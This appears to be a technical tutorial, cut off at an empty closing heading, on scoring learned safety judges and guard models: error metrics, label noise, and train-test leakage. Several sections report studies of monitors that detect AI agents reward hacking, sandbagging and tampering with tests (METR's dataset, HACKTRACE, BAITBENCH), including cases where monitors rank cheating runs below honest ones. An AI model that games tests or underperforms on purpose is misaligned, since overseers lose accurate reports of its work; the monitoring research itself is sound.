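# Learned classifiers as judges of AI model outputs: data splits, leakage, and reporting precision, recall and F1

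## What a learned judge does and how its errors are counted

A learned judge is a classifier trained on labelled examples to decide whether an AI model's output is unsafe. Researchers use learned judges to score safety tests, in which they send a model thousands of dangerous or manipulative requests and count the answers it should not have given. A published safety figure therefore depends on the judge as well as the model being tested. Companies also run this kind of classifier in live services, where it is called a guard model or guardrail, to stop unsafe answers from reaching users.

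Human readers would be the natural choice to mark the outputs, but there are too many to read. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 harmful behaviours to request and compared 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. One output per combination would make about 300,000 outputs. Many combinations do not apply (an attack through an image needs a model that accepts images), but the remainder is still far more than a research group can read. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) agree that people would ideally do the judging, but call this infeasible at scale for both benchmarks and live filters.

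The simplest substitute for a learned judge is a fixed rule that searches the output for stock phrases of refusal and counts the output as unsafe if it finds none. Mazeika and colleagues found that under such rules, the measured success rate of an attack could shift by up to 30% depending on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the tested model was allowed to write. These rules also count an output as safe if it opens with a refusal but then complies. Fixed rules work better for literal questions, such as whether a model has reproduced copyrighted text. The same team checks this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the passages.

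A prompted judge is a general language model given the request, the output and a short instruction to judge whether the output is harmful. It needs no labelled data, and changing the definition of harm only requires editing the instruction. But a company that owns the model and serves it remotely can change it without notice or withdraw it within a year, which is why Mazeika and colleagues wanted an open classifier for their benchmark.

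A judge is learned if someone has adjusted the model's weights on labelled verdicts. Learned judges also receive written instructions, so having a prompt does not distinguish them from judges that are only prompted. A few systems fall between the two kinds. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models trained to apply whatever written policy the user supplies. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models, and that the models are slow and costly to run over everything on a platform.

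### From output to flag

The HarmBench classifier, for example, was released by Mazeika and colleagues with their benchmark. They took Llama 2 13B chat, a general language model from Meta, and trained it further to say whether an output exhibits a given harmful behaviour. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reproduces the template for the classifier's text input, which contains a statement of the task, the behaviour, the output under review, a list of rules and an instruction to answer yes or no. Under the rules, vague or very short instances of the behaviour do not count, nor do outputs that only discuss it. If the behaviour involves programming, the output must contain code.

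Before the judge writes either word, it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token it might write next, and converts the logits into probabilities. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, turns the two relevant probabilities into a single score:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, and a "Yes" logit that is 2 higher than the other gives 0.88. Some developers train the judge on this score directly. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), for example, describes a judge trained to move its probability of "Yes" towards each example's label.

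A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Choosing the word with the larger logit, as Gao does with the HarmBench classifier, is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. The judge then flags an output that scores 0.62 and passes one that scores 0.35. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch both, but it would also flag some harmless outputs that score in the same range.

Some judges don't show users a score. Meta's Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, the codes of the categories it violates. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the Llama Guard models leaves the score field empty, according to the documentation page *Llama Guard*. Anyone who runs the open weights can still read the token probabilities, but a user who sees only the label can't adjust the threshold. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that offers a coarse adjustment. Qwen3Guard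 labels content safe, controversial or unsafe, and counts controversial cases as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a judge that works inside the model it protects and reads that model's internal computations instead of text. As the model processes a conversation, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. A small trained module combines the hidden states of several layers, using weights that vary from token to token, and produces a probability for each category of risk. If any probability crosses its category's threshold, the module flags that position, so a service can stop an answer partway through. The module does not change the protected model. Because it reuses hidden states that the model has already computed, it added only 0.82 to 2.26% end-to-end overhead when serving a model with 122 billion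 parameters.

Several judges that researchers still use in 2026 are one to three years old. The HarmBench classifier dates from 2024, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* still treats it as the official judge for that benchmark. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a single model that detects harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model, and *PGuard* compares its model with both Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. Version numbers matter when reading older comparisons, such as the one by Eiras and colleagues, which tested Llama Guard 3.

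### The four counts and the measures built on them

To score a judge, an evaluator needs outputs that already have a reference label, which is treated as the correct verdict. Here, "unsafe" is the positive class. Suppose a test contains 10,000 outputs, 200 of them unsafe, and the judge flags 260, of which 160 are unsafe. These numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them. Each output falls into one of four cells, depending on its reference label and the judge's verdict.

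| | Unsafe by reference label | Safe by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives (TP) | 100 false positives (FP) | 260 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives (FN) | 9,700 true negatives (TN) | 9,740 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 160 / 260 = 0.615 |
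| Recall, also sensitivity or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 40 / 200 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 100 / 9,800 = 1.02% |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 9,700 / 9,800 = 98.98% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all outputs | 9,860 / 10,000 = 98.6% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 320 / 460 = 0.696 |

Readers misjudge error rates when they overlook the denominator. The 100 false alarms are about 1% of the safe outputs, which sounds negligible, but they are also 38% of everything the judge flagged. A person reviewing the flags will notice the 38%. The size of the gap between the two percentages depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are unsafe (2% here).

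Accuracy is close to useless at this base rate. A judge that never flags anything gets the 9,800 safe outputs right and scores 98%, only 0.6 points below the judge in the example. But it misses every unsafe output, so its recall and F1 are both 0. Its precision is undefined because the number of flags, which is the denominator, is zero.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays closer to the lower of the two. A judge that flags all 10,000 outputs has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of these is a respectable-looking 0.51, but the F1 is 0.039. The formula leaves out true negatives, so F1 would be the same if the test had contained 10,000 more safe outputs and the judge had passed them all.

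AUC, also written AUROC, is a common measure that is calculated from the scores behind the flags. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so it describes the ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. The example contains 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 such pairs. In 160 × 9,700 of them, the unsafe output lies above the threshold and the safe one below it, so the ranking is certainly right. In 40 × 100 it is certainly wrong. The four counts don't determine the ranking in the remaining pairs, so the AUC could be anything from 0.79 to 0.998. Because AUC and a single pair of precision and recall values are only loosely related, a report that gives just one of them leaves out a good deal of information.

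Readers can often use these definitions to recover counts that a paper leaves out. Eiras and colleagues tested four learned judges on 100 outputs, half of them unsafe, and reported a false negative rate of 0.12 and a false positive rate of 0.22 for the HarmBench classifier. It therefore had 44 true positives, 6 false negatives and 11 false positives, which gives a precision of 0.80, a figure their table does not list. WildGuard, the best of the four, had 1 false negative and 6 false positives, for a precision of 0.89. Both precisions would fall sharply on a log where 2% of outputs were unsafe, instead of half.

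Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reports a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% for the judge on English outputs from an in-house test set. For the other supported languages, recall drops to 43% and the false positive rate to 3%, so the judge flags a smaller share of both harmful and harmless outputs. The card again omits precision. The English recall and F1 suggest a precision near 55%, but this is a rough estimate because Meta averages each figure over 13 categories of harm.

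Gao's comparison shows how much these numbers can matter to a safety result. He ran four judges on the same 596 outputs, using the majority vote of three human annotators as the reference label for each output. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small open models that he prompted with a short rubric. The first three columns of figures are his, and the last is calculated from them.

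| Judge | Kind | Precision | Recall | F1 | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | learned | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.899 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.294 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.111 | 3% |

The human majority called about 45% of the outputs harmful. A researcher who relied on the last judge would have reported 3%, and could have cited the judge's precision of 0.889 as support.

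The comparison shows that the choice of judge can move a reported rate of unsafe outputs by tens of percentage points while the outputs stay the same. It does not support a general conclusion about prompted judges, because Gao did not tune the rubric and left the large commercial models for future work. The data also favour the HarmBench classifier, since its developers aimed for high accuracy on this set. Gao measured the classifier's accuracy at 0.901, whereas *HarmMetric Eval* puts its agreement with HarmBench's human labels at 0.825. A different template or a different selection of items might explain the gap.

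### Training, validation and test data

A judge with billions of parameters can memorise many of its training examples, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it will handle new ones. Developers therefore split their labelled records into three parts.

The learning algorithm compares the judge's answers on the training set with the reference labels and adjusts the judge's weights to reduce the disagreement. People use the validation set to decide when to stop training, which of several candidate judges to keep, and where to put the threshold. Each decision favours whatever did best on the validation records, partly by luck, so the score on those records comes out a little too high. The test set gives a score without this upward bias, but only if nobody uses it to choose anything. In the running example, the 10,000 outputs are the test set.

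The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much choosing a setting on test data can raise a reported score. Its largest judge averages an F1 of 90.0 on seven English benchmarks for classifying requests, ahead of every competitor in the table. According to a note in the report, that average uses whichever of the strict and loose modes scored better on each benchmark. With the mode held fixed, the published scores average 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival judge, PolyGuard. The Qwen team has some justification for its method, because the benchmarks define harm differently and a user who knows which definition applies could pick the mode beforehand. Without that knowledge, a user has no way to get the 90.0 average.

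The names of the sets are not reliable either. The 596 outputs that Gao used as a test set come from what HarmBench calls a validation set. Anyone reading a judge's score therefore has to find out how its developers used the records.

The standard method is a random split, which shuffles the whole log and then assigns, say, 80% of the records to training and 10% to each of the other sets. Every record has the same chance of landing in the test set, so the test outputs differ from the training outputs only by chance. A score from such a split carries over to the judge's future work under two assumptions. First, future outputs must resemble the logged ones, with the same kinds of request, the same sort of model answering and the same share of unsafe answers. Second, future outputs must be independent of the logged ones, meaning that having seen the training records gives the judge no special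 help with future outputs. The test records must be just as independent of the training records if they are to stand in for future outputs.

If both assumptions hold, the recall of 0.80 is a fair estimate, within sampling error, of the share of unsafe outputs that the judge will catch next month. Both assumptions can fail with evaluation logs. Testers send the same prompt to many models, so a random split can leave near-copies of one record on both sides of the split, and next month's outputs may come from a model that did not exist when the log was made.

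## Turning an evaluation log into labelled examples

Before an evaluation log can be used to train or test a judge, someone has to divide it into examples, each pairing an input for the judge with a reference label. They must decide how much of the record makes one example, what counts as unsafe, who assigns the label and which fields the judge may see. Mistakes at this stage usually affect both training and test records, so testing on held-out records rarely exposes them.

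### Units, definitions, labellers and inputs

For a chatbot, the natural unit to label is one response, which is what the HarmBench classifier judges. The choice is harder for an agent, a model that works through a task over many turns, running code or using other tools, because a single turn may look harmless out of context. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), each label applies to a whole run. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gathered 10,919 runs on software and research tasks to check how well monitors detect reward hacking (exploiting the test instead of doing the task) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Its monitors receive each run in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in each chunk for context. Anyone training a judge on such chunks would have to decide whether a chunk that shows none of the labelled behaviour should inherit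 the run's positive label.

The choice of unit also changes the base rate. Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the running example were turns from 1,000 runs of ten turns each. The 200 unsafe turns could fill 20 runs completely or be spread across 200 runs, one in each, so between 2% and 20% of runs could be unsafe.

The definition of unsafe must specify whether a failed attempt counts. METR counts it, partly because success is hard to define for many of these behaviours, and partly because models may try to sandbag before they can do it competently. By contrast, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents small prediction tasks with a shortcut planted in the data, and judged only the solution each agent submitted. An agent that looked at off-limits answers while exploring, but left no trace of them in its submission, did not count as a reward hacker.

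Labellers need such rules in writing. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the researchers gave Claude Fable a short description of each behaviour, some annotated transcripts and finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours. The model drafted a structured rubric, which the researchers reviewed and rewrote by hand. They especially wanted to avoid false positives in severe cases.

The labeller may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and large datasets often combine them. METR's contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 runs. The other 8,229 have a benign label because nobody had detected or induced bad behaviour in them. METR estimates that 6% of these labels, or about 490, are wrong. By comparison, the reviewed runs include 171 in which a model misbehaved without being prompted to.

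METR found its natural cases of reward hacking through anomalous scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, followed by manual review. This process could easily have missed a hack with an ordinary score and none of the keywords. METR therefore warns against treating the frequency of its labels as a base rate. Labelling only the examples that a screen picks out also distorts recall, as discussed in the section on sampling error.

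The judge's input should contain only fields that will be available when it has to give a verdict. The labeller can use other evidence, such as a hidden test or a later investigation, which may make the label more accurate, as long as it stays out of the judge's input.

### Attempted and successful cheating in HACKTRACE

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two definitions of cheating on the same 173,561 coding runs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three turns to solve each programming problem. It saw a test file and, after a failed turn, feedback from running the tests. In one version of the task it could edit the test file, and in the other only its solution. A separate set of 12 hidden test cases per problem showed whether the solution really worked.

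A run is positive under the attempt label if its final files show tampering with the tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible cases or another attempt to get around the evaluation. It is positive under the success label if it also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. A run in which the agent deletes one failing test but still fails another visible test is therefore positive under the attempt label and negative under the success label.

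The team trained monitors on each label and scored them on both. Most of their monitors, like PGuard, read a model's internal states instead of its text. The team measured within-problem AUC by computing the AUC separately for every problem that had both positive and negative runs, then averaging over problems. A monitor therefore can't raise its score just by detecting which problems tend to lead to cheating. These are the results where the tests were editable.

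| What the monitor reads | Trained on attempts, scored on attempts | Trained on successes, scored on attempts | Trained on successes, scored on successes | Trained on attempts, scored on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states during writing, averages and last tokens | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 | 0.752 |
| Internal states during writing, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 | 0.721 |
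| Internal states on rereading the final files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 | 0.819 |
| Internal states after a question about honesty | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 | 0.815 |
| Text of the final files (CodeBERT) | 0.981 | 0.252 | 0.737 | 0.756 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance. At 0.133, the monitor ranked attempts the wrong way round, giving the honest run the higher score in about 87% of pairs. Someone who tested the same monitor only against the success label would have seen an AUC of 0.927 and missed the problem. The success columns are less certain than the attempt columns because they rest on 333 positive runs from 20 problems, and three of those problems account for 80% of the runs.

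Much of the reversal comes from how the success label changed the training data. Among the training runs with editable tests, 11,003 contained an attempt, but only 294 of those met the success definition. The other 97% went into training as negatives, alongside honest work. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a shortage of positive examples could explain the result instead, by training only on editable-test runs and cutting the attempt-labelled positives to 294, drawn from the same problems. One monitor still reached 0.94 on attempts and another 0.99, compared with 0.44 and 0.18 with the success label. Removing the failed attempts from the negatives raised the two low figures only to 0.51 and 0.65.

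The choice of label mattered much less when the agent could not edit the tests. In that setting, 4,304 of the 5,466 attempts in the test set also counted as successes, so the two labels mostly coincided. Some monitors trained on success lost 0.05 to 0.15 AUC on failed attempts, and others scored about 0.99 whichever label they were trained on. The reversal appeared again with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when the tests were editable. Monitors trained on success scored 0.45 to 0.70 AUC on attempts, and those trained on attempts scored at least 0.84.

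The attempt label seems the better choice for a safety monitor, since a failed attempt shows the same behaviour as a successful one. But the first and third columns of the table measure different things, so a score is meaningful only if the reader knows which definition it uses.

Nearly 20% of the runs are positive, but this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the prompts encouraged shortcuts. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version also described hard-coding as acceptable. When the team removed that permission from the read-only prompt, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" did not lower the share, which was 19.5%, compared with 16.3% under the original prompt.

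The team assigned each programming problem to either the training set or the test set. This is a grouped split, which the next section explains. The training set has 133,009 runs on 375 problems, and the test set has 40,552 runs on 315 others. The team moved 125 problems to the test set so that it would contain both versions of the task. To keep the two sets separate, the team then discarded 18,083 training runs on those problems.

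### How Jiang and colleagues checked their labels

GPT-5.4 assigned most of the labels. It received the problem, the original and final tests, the final files and the results of the visible and hidden tests, and chose one of eight categories. To save work, the team at first sent it only runs that had passed or changed the visible tests and whose solutions met a minimum length, and labelled all other runs negative by rule.

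This screen missed 8,413 positives. Most were failed attempts to hard-code or special-case the answers, or runs that emptied the test file without writing a solution. Where the tests were editable, the screen missed about a third of the positives in the test set. The monitors trained on the first labels learned these mistakes, and two of them usually ranked the emptied-test runs below honest failures, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.20.

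The completed labels are based on 136,900 individual judgements. The remaining 36,661 runs are still labelled negative by rule because they failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. In a random sample of 901 such runs, GPT-5.4 found five shortcuts, or 0.55%. The team then repeatedly flipped the labels of a random 0.55% of the rule-based negatives in the test set, which changed the comparisons between monitors by up to 0.006. Several of the gaps between the best monitors are no larger than that, so their ranking is uncertain.

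Two further audits compared the labels with those of a second model and a human annotator. Gemini-2.5-pro's labels matched GPT-5.4's on 95.9% of 107,035 runs from earlier batches. A human annotator who did not know the labels reviewed 305 test runs and agreed on 97.0%. Five of the nine disagreements concerned edits to the test file that the annotator did not regard as shortcuts, so they were more about the definition of a shortcut than about the facts. The annotator had a language model's help in reading the code, and the sample was chosen to cover every category rather than to match the proportions in the collection. The team therefore acknowledges that the 3% disagreement is a check on the labels, not an estimate of their error rate.

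### How label error limits a score

Errors in the reference labels lower even a perfect judge's score. In the running example, 200 of the 10,000 outputs are truly unsafe. If the labeller misses 10% of these and wrongly marks 1% of the safe outputs as unsafe, 180 unsafe outputs and 98 safe ones will be labelled unsafe. A judge that flags exactly the 200 truly unsafe outputs will then appear to have 20 false positives and 98 false negatives.

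| | Against the truth | Against the faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 200 / 200 = 1.00 | 180 / 200 = 0.90 |
| Recall | 200 / 200 = 1.00 | 180 / 278 = 0.65 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 360 / 478 = 0.75 |

The labels in this example are 98.8% accurate, but only 2% of outputs are unsafe, so the 1% error rate on safe outputs causes most of the drop in measured F1. A judge can score an F1 above 0.75 here only by reproducing some of the labeller's mistakes.

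People make such mistakes as well, and their error can be measured. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, describes the method. The researchers gave their annotator 30 control items for which they already knew whether the label was right. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. This gives a correction for the share of wrong labels found in the real audit:

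corrected share = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here *a* is the rate at which the annotator rejects correct labels (0) and *b* is the rate at which the annotator accepts wrong ones (0.29). If the annotator finds that 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the corrected estimate is 0.10 / 0.71, or 14%. The correction is rough because there are so few controls, but it shows why human judgments should be tested for accuracy before they are treated as ground truth.

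### Agreement has to be reported for each model

When nobody knows the true labels, researchers usually report how often two labellers agree. Like accuracy, raw agreement can be misleadingly high when unsafe outputs are rare. Two labellers who each flagged 2% of outputs at random would agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

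In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues used two prompted judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to label 1,258 runs by seven agent models. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. The breakdown by agent model is more informative. Its last two columns cover only a task with random answers, where no honest method could beat chance.

| Agent model | Agreement | Kappa | Random-answer task: flagged by Claude | Random-answer task: flagged by GPT |
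|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8% | 0.956 | 7% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.6% | 0.898 | 5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.0% | 0.900 | 7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% | 0.834 | 25% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 0.847 | 13% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 0.810 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2% | 0.740 | 13% | 33% |

The judges disagreed about one run in 45 for GPT-5.4 and one in eight for Gemini 3 Flash. If a classifier trained on either judge's verdicts did worse on Gemini 3 Flash, the labels might be the cause. The choice of judge would also change the conclusions about the agents. On the random-answer task, the Claude judge flagged the two Gemini models equally often, while the GPT judge flagged Gemini 3 Flash far more often than the other. Prasad and colleagues attribute the low agreement on this task to the judges applying different thresholds for how large a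 gain could still be noise, which a clearer rubric could fix.

Two labellers can agree and both be wrong, so agreement does not establish accuracy. The same team collected 31 blind human annotations, mostly on difficult runs. On 23 runs where the two judges agreed with each other, a person agreed with them 18 times (78%). The rate is presumably higher on ordinary runs, but this sample doesn't show by how much.

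### Judges scored against another judge's verdicts

Training a small judge on a larger model's verdicts is cheap and often sensible. *Protect* (2025) describes a company that did this because many public safety datasets took their labels from keywords, which ignore context. The company's developers had Gemini-2.5-pro propose a new label and an explanation for each record, and checked samples of the changes themselves.

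If the test labels also come from the teacher model, the scores measure how well the student imitates the teacher. Suppose the teacher assigned the 200 unsafe labels in the running example, and a careful human review later found that 30 of those outputs were harmless and that the teacher had labelled 50 unsafe outputs as safe. A student that copies the teacher exactly has a precision, recall and F1 of 1 on the teacher's labels. On the human labels, its precision is 170 / 200 = 0.85, its recall is 170 / 220 = 0.77 and its F1 is 0.81. A student that corrected some of the teacher's errors would score lower on the teacher's labels.

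*HACKTRACE* is open to this objection because GPT-5.4 labelled both sides of the split. The best monitor without an extra pass through the model reached a within-problem AUC of 0.997, but this mainly measures how well it predicts GPT-5.4's verdicts. One simple baseline had a further advantage because its 15 features came from comparing the original and edited tests, and GPT-5.4 was given the result of that comparison when it labelled the runs. This baseline scored 0.988 where the tests were editable. The human audit makes it unlikely that the labels are badly wrong, but 305 runs are too few to distinguish monitors that differ by a few thousandths. The cleanest remedy is a test set labelled by people who haven't seen either model's verdict.

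### Input fields that reveal the label

Jiang and colleagues found another fault in an early version of that baseline. It included a field called "evidence present", which their software filled in only for runs that had gone to GPT-5.4. Under the first screen, those runs were the most likely to be positive, so the field revealed which runs had looked suspicious enough to judge. On problems with read-only tests, the baseline scored 0.883 with the field and exactly 0.500 without it. The lower score was the expected one, because all the other features described edits to the test file, which were impossible on those problems.

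The name of the tested model can also reveal the label. In METR's dataset, all 1,505 runs in which a prompt told the agent to misbehave come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as benign, 988 come from Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, and none come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A classifier trained on these reviewed runs could perfectly separate prompted sandbagging from benign work using the model's name alone.

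METR gave its sandbagging monitor the agent's name and saw no difference in performance. This doesn't show that a learned judge can safely be given the name, because METR's monitors were prompted and so couldn't learn to associate names with labels. Deleting the name may not be enough either, since a learned judge might recognise a model by its style. Adding the 1,801 unreviewed benign runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would weaken the association between model and label, but it would also increase label error.

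The text of a run can also contain the answer. METR's agents often mentioned in their reasoning that they had instructions to sabotage the task. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 remove these mentions and applied the same process to the reasoning of every run, including runs without such instructions. If it had edited only the runs with sabotage instructions, traces of the editing could have become a new clue to the answer.

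### Labels revised with later knowledge

People may correct old verdicts in a log after an investigation finds a hidden exploit or a company rewrites its policy. The correction may well improve the label, but the input has to stay as it was when the output was first judged. If someone also updates a severity field or adds a note to the record, a judge trained on that record will learn from information it won't have when judging new outputs.

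Prasad and colleagues gave their judges each solution's score on a held-out dataset that the agent could never access. The score is legitimate evidence for a label, but a learned judge that also took it as an input would not have it on ordinary tasks that lack a held-out dataset. The score also can't validate the labels. Runs labelled as reward hacking lost far more performance on the held-out data than other runs did, but the judges had the scores when they chose the labels, so the team calls the comparison a coherence check.

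Selective revision is harder to notice. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model, re-examined 1,420 cases in which the model and a benchmark disagreed. It concluded that the benchmark had mislabelled 77% of the model's apparent misses, marking harmless content such as obvious hyperbole as harmful, but only 3% of its apparent false alarms.

In the running example, those rates would turn 31 of the 40 misses into correct passes and 3 of the 100 false alarms into correct flags. Recall would rise from 0.80 to 0.95 and F1 from 0.70 to 0.75, with no change to the judge. The benchmark's labels may be that noisy. But if they tend to mark harmless content as harmful, some of the 160 apparent true positives are probably harmless too, and a review limited to disagreements would miss them. Such a review can only raise the judge's score or leave it unchanged. A fair revision would also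 sample cases where the judge and the label agree, and would hide the judge's verdict from the reviewer.

Scores from before and after a label revision are not comparable. Under Jiang and colleagues' first labels, the monitor that reads averages and last tokens beat the one that reads the eight highest-scoring tokens, by 0.982 to 0.980 over all test problems. Under the completed labels it lost, by 0.974 to 0.987, partly because the new labels also changed the settings that the team's selection rule chose for it. Attaching a dated label version to each score would let readers see which labels each comparison used. *Hard or Mislabeled?* went further and fixed its analysis in three dated amendments before collecting any human labels.

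## Leakage through shared prompts, tasks and near-copies

Even a carefully labelled log gives a misleading score if the judge was, in effect, developed on the test records. This is a form of leakage, the use of information during development that would not be available to the judge in deployment. Leakage usually raises the measured score but can also lower it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which collects reviews of errors in research that relies on machine learning and sorts the leakage into eight types. The examples in the right-hand column apply these types to learned judges.

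| Type of leakage | Example for a learned judge |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developer reports the score on the training records |
| Pre-processing on training and test data together | The developer duplicates rare unsafe records to balance the classes, then splits the log |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | The developer uses all the records to choose the most predictive input fields |
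| Duplicates | The same prompt and output appear in training and test |
| Illegitimate features | The input includes a field that depends on the label, such as "evidence present" in *HACKTRACE* |
| Temporal leakage | Some training records are later than the test records |
| Non-independence | Training and test contain different models' answers to one prompt |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The developer leaves out the outputs that labellers disagreed about |

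The 2022 preprint counts 329 affected papers in 17 fields, based on 20 reviews. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), draws on 22 reviews but lowers the count to 294 papers in the same number of fields. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a lower bound because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They also reran the civil war prediction studies that claimed a large advantage for complex models over simple statistical ones. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better.

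Sampling bias is the least familiar entry in the table, and earlier work did not count it as leakage. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) may be an example. The team trained small classifiers to replace slower judges, and one had an F1 of 0.547 on held-out data but 0.800 on the part of the data where a panel of existing judges largely agreed. The team interprets the increase as a sign that noisy labels were lowering the score, but dropping the contested outputs probably also dropped the hardest ones.

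### How near-copies get into a log

Evaluation logs contain many near-copies, which are duplicates or otherwise not independent of each other. Jeon and colleagues built their training data by sending 9,968 prompts to 16 models, with four attack techniques and two randomness settings. This produced 563,216 prompt-response pairs, an average of 56.5 per prompt. The average was 99 for the datasets they ran in every configuration.

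All the pairs from one prompt contain the same request, which is part of the judge's input. A classifier can therefore learn that a particular question tends to get harmful answers, and use this to judge another model's answer to it. Jeon and colleagues call this memorisation rather than detection of harmful responses.

Logs also contain subtler relatives:

- A tester may sample the same model several times on one prompt, and get answers that differ by a few words.
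- An attack template, such as a role-play framing, may wrap hundreds of different requests in the same text.
- Successive turns of an agent's run share a task and much of their context, as do the overlapping chunks that METR gave its monitors.

A random split separates many of these relatives. If a share *p* of the log goes into training and a test record belongs to a family of *m* records, the chance that at least one relative is in training is about

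1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1)

If a random split puts 80% of the log in training, a record with one relative has an 80% chance of having a relative in the training set. The chance rises to 96% with two relatives and 99.8% with four. With 56 relatives, at least one is practically certain to be in training.

### What shared records do to recall

Let *q* be the share of unsafe test outputs that have a relative in training. The measured recall is then a weighted average:

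measured recall = q × (recall on outputs with a relative) + (1 − q) × (recall on the others)

In the running example, the judge caught 160 of 200 unsafe outputs. Suppose 150 of the 200 have exactly one relative elsewhere in the log and 50 have none. A random split with 80% in training would place the relatives of about 120 outputs in the training set, so *q* is 0.6.

| | Unsafe outputs | Caught | Recall |
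|---|---|---|---|
| With a relative in training | 120 | 114 | 0.95 |
| Without one | 80 | 46 | 0.575 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

If next month's prompts are all new, and the judge handles them as it handled the 80 unrelated outputs, it will catch 115 of 200 unsafe outputs and miss 85. Users relying on the published recall of 0.80 would expect it to miss 40. Even if false alarms stayed at 100, precision would fall from 0.615 to 0.535 and F1 from 0.696 to 0.554.

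A reader who knows *q* can work out the lowest possible recall on the unrelated outputs. Recall on the related outputs can't exceed 1, so recall on the unrelated ones must be at least (R − q) / (1 − q), where *R* is the measured recall. If the measured recall is 0.80 and *q* is 0.6, this minimum is 0.5. With the same measured recall and a *q* of 0.8 or more, the minimum is zero, so the measured recall doesn't guarantee any recall on new prompts.

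The share of copies has to be counted among unsafe outputs specifically, because benign copies can make the false positive rate look better than it is but can't inflate recall. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) audited several prompt datasets for exact copies, and all the copies it found across datasets were benign.

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports results for a classifier that sorts purchases into categories by their descriptions. Under a random split, accuracy was 54.0% on descriptions that also appeared in training, 29.6% on new ones and 43.8% overall, so about 58% of the test descriptions were repeats. A split that kept all copies of a description on the same side gave an accuracy of 40.4%. The random split had therefore inflated the score by 3.4 points, much less than the 24.4-point gap between repeated and new descriptions.

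One reason may be that descriptions with no copy in the training data tend to be unusual, which makes them harder to classify anyway. Near-copies also remained on both sides of the grouped split. The 0.575 in the running example needs the same caution, since outputs without relatives may be odd in other ways. Breaking a leaky test set down by *q* is a quick way to find a problem, but measuring its size requires making a new split and retraining the judge.

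### Measured effects on safety classifiers

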